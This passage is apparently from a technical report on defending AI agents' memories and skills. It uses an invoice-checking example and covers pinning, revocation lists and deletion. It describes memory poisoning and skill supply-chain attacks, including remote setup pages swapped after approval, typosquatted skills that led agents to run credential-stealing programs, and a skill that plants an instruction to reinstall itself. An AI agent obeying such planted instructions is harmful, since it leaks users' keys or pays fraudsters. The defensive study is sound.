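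Advice that sounds sensible can still do harm. Suppose B suggests treating differences of less than €5 between an invoice and its order as rounding errors. The checking service could have a test agent process the same 50 old invoices with and without this advice in memory. With the advice, the agent would probably interrupt employees less often, but it would also accept an invoice that was €4.90 too high. A supplier that learned of the rule could add €4.90 to every invoice.

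If *M* is the existing memory, *e* the new entry and *B*(*M*, *q*) the agent's answer to question *q*, the entry's effect is the set

{*q* : *B*(*M* ∪ {*e*}, *q*) ≠ *B*(*M*, *q*)}.

As in a sandbox test, the service should repeat each question several times. Pan and colleagues also test the agent without any memory. They attribute a bad answer to the poisoned memory only if the agent answers correctly both without memory and with clean memory. Otherwise the service might blame an entry for a wrong answer when the agent can't answer the question anyway.

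The test questions must relate to the entry. Pulipaka and colleagues found that searches for related requests returned the false memory 90–98% of the time, compared with 3–18% for unrelated ones, so a general set of questions could miss almost all of its effect. The service should put the entry directly into the test agent's context and ask about every important action it might influence. It should also run the test on the weakest model that will use the memory.

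Trial questions, like sandbox tests, can't establish whether a remembered fact is true. They can show that a payment depends on the supplier's notice, which is a good reason to call the supplier, but not which account is right.

A system can keep judging advice by its results after agents start using it. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, checks how tasks turned out and stores the verdicts with the memories involved. It gives less weight to risky memories and retires outdated or conflicting ones. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did better with MemGuard than with the strongest earlier method tested, and continuing to use the verdicts helped more than filtering the memories once.

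This works best when mistakes show up quickly, but a payment to a fraudster's account looks successful until the supplier asks why it hasn't received the money.

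## Updates, remote content and revocation after approval

Suppose agent A has used version 1.4 of "invoice-reader" for a month since its approval. What A does with the skill at time *t* depends on three things:

behaviour(*t*) = *F*(*S*, *R*(*t*), *E*(*t*)).

*S* is the skill's files, *R*(*t*) is everything they load from outside at time *t*, such as web pages, software packages and online services, and *E*(*t*) is the model and software that run them at that time. The manufacturer approved one version of *S* after testing it with the *R* and *E* of that day. Checking the hash in the approval record can detect changes to *S* but not to *R*.

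### Two skills that passed and then changed

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated the problem with *R*. It wrote a skill called "brand-landingpage", which claimed to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. Instead of including setup instructions, the skill sent the agent to a web page for them. AIR controlled the page's address, which at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. The scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh all passed the skill.

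Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, though a real attacker could have used everything the agent had access to.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and the firm was launching a skill marketplace of its own at the time. The demonstration is convincing even without the figure, because none of the skill's files changed, so scanning them again or comparing their hashes would have found nothing.

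A malicious campaign the following month changed *S* instead. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from the research team of the security company Zenity, reconstructs what happened to a family of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool:

- On July 2 the attacker copied Paperclip's repository under a very similar name.
- By July 5 the copied skills were on skills.sh and collecting installs. Their files were identical to the originals.
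- On July 11 the attacker added a setup guide that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and keys. The skills were eighth on the site's trending list that day.
- On August 2 GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

This is the family with 1.7 million downloads. Zenity Labs stresses that the total combines installs of several related skills and doesn't count unique users, so the number of victims is unknown.

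### Renewed approval after every change

The usual remedy is to pin the skill, which means accepting only the exact version that passed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends this over following the "latest" version. For "invoice-reader", it would work like this:

1. The checking service records the hash of the approved directory and of every package the skill needs.
2. When the supplier publishes version 1.5, the fetching program puts it in quarantine as a new import. A continues to use 1.4.
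3. Version 1.5 goes through the signature check, the static check and the sandbox test.
4. If it passes, the operator activates it in place of 1.4.
5. If the hash of the active copy changes in any other way, the harness disables the skill and withdraws its permissions.

The pin has to be a hash, because a publisher can attach an old version's name to new content. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that attackers did this in June 2026 to a widely used tool for automating software releases.

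Moltis, another agent program, has a version of step 5. Its *Third-Party Skills Security* distinguishes three states: a skill is "installed" when its repository is on disk, "trusted" when the user has marked it as reviewed, and "enabled" when the agent can use it. Moltis records the repository's commit, an identifier for one saved version of all its files. If the current commit differs from the recorded one, Moltis disables all the repository's skills and marks them untrusted. The user has to trust them again before enabling them.

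This is a good default, but "trusted" only means that somebody clicked a button. The commit also stays the same when a program edits a file without committing the change, so the rule, as documented, might miss an agent rewriting its own copy of a skill. Hashing the files themselves would catch that.

Strict pinning creates a lot of work. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) points out that every edit, even renaming a variable, cancels the verdict. It proposes a looser fingerprint that stays similar when a skill changes slightly, which helps a reviewer find the approved version to compare with. Exact hashes then show which parts are unchanged.

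If only the reference file differs in version 1.5, a person can read just that file. The sandbox test must still cover the whole skill, since a new line in the reference file can change how a model uses an old script.

### Pages, packages and services outside the skill

Pinning the files would not have stopped AIR. The manufacturer can forbid skills that take instructions from outside, or it can treat the linked pages as part of the package:

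1. The checking service lists every address in the instructions and scripts.
2. It downloads each page that contains instructions and stores it in quarantine with its hash.
3. It checks the pages together with the skill.
4. It replaces the links with links to the stored copies, and records a new hash for the altered skill.
5. The harness blocks the original addresses while A uses the skill.

An agent must read the stored copy of a remote page, because a server can send one page to a checker and another to an agent. The page may link to further pages, and it is simplest to refuse any skill that needs those linked pages.

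Packages need the same treatment. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a script requested a package without specifying a version. A reviewer could not have found a problem, because no malicious version existed yet. When one appeared, the script would install it without any change to the skill. A lockfile like SkillFortify's prevents this and takes the author almost no effort.

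Nobody can freeze an exchange rate, however. The small service that fetches the rate for the script could hold back any rate that differs from the previous day's by more than 5% until a person checks it, but a false rate within that limit would still get through.

Regular retesting can catch some changes in outside services. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes Unbrowse, a system whose skills call web services that may change without notice. Every six hours, Unbrowse calls the services that are safe to test and compares the structure of their replies with the documented structure. It removes skills with confirmed failures from search results until they pass again.

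Checking the structure of a reply mainly shows whether a skill still works. A reply with the right structure can still contain a false number or a malicious instruction, so a security retest has to repeat the sandbox test and compare the new log with the old one. The manufacturer could run this retest monthly, and immediately whenever A gets a new model.

### Waiting before an update

Many software teams wait a few days before installing a new version, hoping someone else will find any malware first. This delay quickly became a standard feature of the programs that install JavaScript packages: pnpm and Yarn added it in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026 (Nesbitt, 2026). According to Datadog Security Labs, even a one-day delay would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library.

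The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to discover the malware:

| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal | Would a seven-day delay have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| An extension for the code editor VS Code | 18 minutes | Yes |
| The Paperclip attacker's two Python packages | Under two hours each | Yes |
| The same attacker's skills | Three weeks | No |
| Another skill that Zenity found | Several months | No |

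The first row comes from Schneider and the next two from Zenity Labs. The last is from Zenity (2026), which reported that the skill passed 250,000 installs before anyone noticed. The second and third rows are worth comparing because they involve the same attacker. Researchers and automated scanners watch the main Python registry closely, but they apparently didn't watch skills.sh as closely. A week's delay is therefore less useful for skills than for ordinary packages, at least for now.

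Waiting also holds back security fixes. Willison (2025) gives this as the one argument against waiting, since attackers can exploit a known flaw during the delay, and recommends watching security advisories closely. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) distinguishes deliberate delay from neglecting updates, and cites earlier work that links outdated packages to security risk.

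Several of these programs let users exempt packages they trust from the wait. This is risky because a trusted publisher can still release something harmful, as happened with the VS Code extension, which came from a verified publisher. It is better to exempt a single release after an independent advisory confirms that it fixes a serious flaw. Release notes aren't enough, since an attacker can describe malware as an urgent fix.

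If version 1.4 of "invoice-reader" turned out to have such a flaw, the manufacturer could disable it at once, skip the waiting period for 1.5 and still run every check. Employees might have to process invoices by hand for a day.

### Withdrawing a key or a skill

Removing a skill from a registry prevents new installs but doesn't remove existing ones. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that people who had installed one of the Zenity skills had to remove it by hand. Copies can also remain in other repositories, as happened with TrojanPony.

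Importers therefore need some way to learn that an approval no longer holds. A publisher or registry can provide a signed revocation list:

1. The list contains the hashes of withdrawn skills and memory entries and the identifiers of withdrawn keys, each with a date and a reason.
2. It also has a serial number and an expiry time.
3. The importer's checking service downloads it every hour, say, and verifies the signature.
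4. The harness disables anything on the list.
5. If the list expires and no new one arrives, the service stops approving imports and alerts the operator.

If the revocation list had no expiry time, an attacker could keep a revoked skill active by blocking the download or sending an old list. The key that signs the list must also be separate from the keys it can revoke. Otherwise, someone who stole the supplier's signing key could publish a list showing no revocations.

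When a supplier revokes a key, the importer must decide what to do with everything the key has already signed. If a thief stole the key on 10 November, its October signatures may still be good, but the thief can backdate new ones. The importer can keep the October skills only if an independent record, such as Sigstore's public log, shows that their signatures existed before the theft. Without such a record, it should disable them all until the supplier signs them again with a new key.

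An old version of a skill may still run after the software has switched to a safe one. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of calling a skill after an update. In 12 runs, the software reused a saved reference to code it had loaded earlier. All 12 ran the old version although the records named the new one, and six caused the harm that the update should have prevented. None of the 24 runs that first looked up or verified the version had this problem.

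Zhang and colleagues also tested how to repair such faults. Two small models working from ordinary logs and version records restored safe, useful behaviour in 76 of 154 cases. A fixed rule that compared the hashes of the code that actually ran and checked saved references did so in 100 cases. Restoring approved versions and restarting everything did so in 107. The safest response to a revocation is therefore to end every session that used the skill and restart the agent.

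Deleting a skill's folder may not undo what the skill has already done. Zenity Labs found a skill that told the agent to add an instruction to its own permanent prompt, so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. An agent may also have copied code from the skill into skills it wrote itself. If the malicious part of a skill may have run, Zenity Labs advises replacing every password and key it could have read. The activity log and the list of granted permissions show which ones.

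### Revoked memories that agents still act on

Many memory systems keep a revoked entry and mark it invalid, which preserves the history for audits. The revocation takes effect only if something checks the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems by giving each one an old policy that allowed something harmful and a new policy that prohibited it.

In one setup they recorded the revocation explicitly. In the other they supplied ordinary text that said the policy had changed, and left the system to work out the rest:

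| System | Explicit revocation | Revocations it recorded from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Marks the old policy but still returns it | 4 of 9 |
| Zep | Not possible | 6 of 9, but applications can't see the mark |
| mem0 | Hides the old policy by default | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Keeps only the new policy | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Keeps only the new policy | 0 of 9 |

The researchers then asked nine models an ordinary question that depended on the policy. They used Graphiti and a version of mem0 with its default filter turned off, because both returned explicitly revoked entries. Both systems always ranked the revoked policy above its replacement. The models took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. They never took it when a filter removed revoked entries before the model saw them.

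An instruction to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. The models received the text of both policies without dates or marks, so they had no reliable way to tell which was outdated. The rate was 12.9% when the operator's instructions also prohibited the harmful action and 81% when they did not, but the two groups used different scenarios.

The 43.1% doesn't apply to mem0 with its normal settings and an explicit revocation. But suppliers usually announce changes in ordinary emails. If B writes that its earlier notice about the bank account was wrong, then judging by these tests, A's memory system could easily store the correction next to the notice and treat both as current. The manufacturer should have its software mark the notice by its identifier rather than rely on a model to detect the contradiction.

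Filtering also works less well once an agent has acted on the revoked entry, because the agent may record its decision as a new entry that nobody has revoked. When Shen and colleagues wrote such decisions directly into Graphiti's memory, the next agent took the harmful action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter. When they used Graphiti's normal procedure, which discarded most of the records, the rate was 7.5%.

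A second agent that reads the same memory isn't an independent check. After one agent had chosen the harmful action, a reviewing agent with its own question also chose it in 96.3% of cases. Filtering what both agents read reduced that rate to zero.

### What remains after deletion

Even if operators delete an entry completely instead of marking it, the information often survives. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that the same fact may also be in logs, summaries, search indexes, shared memories and skills. Such derived material can make up a large part of an agent's memory. In a test with 2,795 conversation turns, *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 memories that a model had written from them. It also found that one version of mem0 copied the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

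OpenClaw has one of the more thorough deletion features and documents the feature's limits in detail. Its `forget` command works on whole conversations, which OpenClaw calls sessions. It first marks the selected sessions as forgotten so that OpenClaw won't import them into memory again. It then removes the entries derived from them, along with the related search data and exact quotations.

Suppose A ran on OpenClaw and had read the supplier's notice in one session. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* implies the following for the various copies:

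| Copy of the notice | What `forget` does |
|---|---|
| A summary whose origins the software tracked | Removes it |
| An exact quotation in a memory file | Removes the whole line |
| A paraphrase whose origin nobody recorded | Leaves it |
| A note that A wrote directly into a memory file | Reports the file if it detected the edit, and removes only matching lines |
| The original conversation | Leaves it |
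| Exports, outside backups and other plugins' memories | Leaves them |
| Another agent's memory | Leaves it until someone runs the command for that agent |

If an entry combines several sources, deleting one of them deletes the whole entry. If A had merged the notice with the delivery date and the payment terms, deleting the notice would also remove the date and terms stored in that entry. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* rules out asking a model to subtract one source from an entry. This is sensible because the model might leave part of the false claim behind, and A can build a new summary from the remaining sources.

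OpenClaw also lets users preview a deletion. An empty preview means the command found nothing more to remove, but the documentation warns that this is "not a certificate that no related information remains".

To find paraphrases of a deleted entry, a system needs a complete record, kept from the start, of what each memory was derived from. *Always-On Agents* notes that careless summarising destroys the links a deletion would have to follow. If the links exist, the system can use the order proposed in *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) and first withdraw everything derived from the deleted entry, then restore only the parts it has repaired and checked. A would lack some useful memories for a while, but it wouldn't act on half-repaired ones.

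The claim can also come back from outside, because OpenClaw's block applies only to the forgotten session. If B sends the same notice in a new conversation, A can store it again. The manufacturer could keep a list of rejected account numbers outside A's memory and compare new entries with it. That would help against fraud, but it would defeat a deletion made for privacy, because the list keeps the number.

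After deleting the notice, the manufacturer should search every store it controls for the account number and have a test agent with a copy of A's memory prepare a payment to the supplier. It should also ask indirect questions, such as which bank the company used for order 77, because *Always-On Agents* cites research in which supposedly forgotten facts resurfaced this way. If the old notice still influences an answer, some copy has survived. Even if it doesn't, the questions may have missed a copy, so the payment session should keep comparing every account number with the supplier register.
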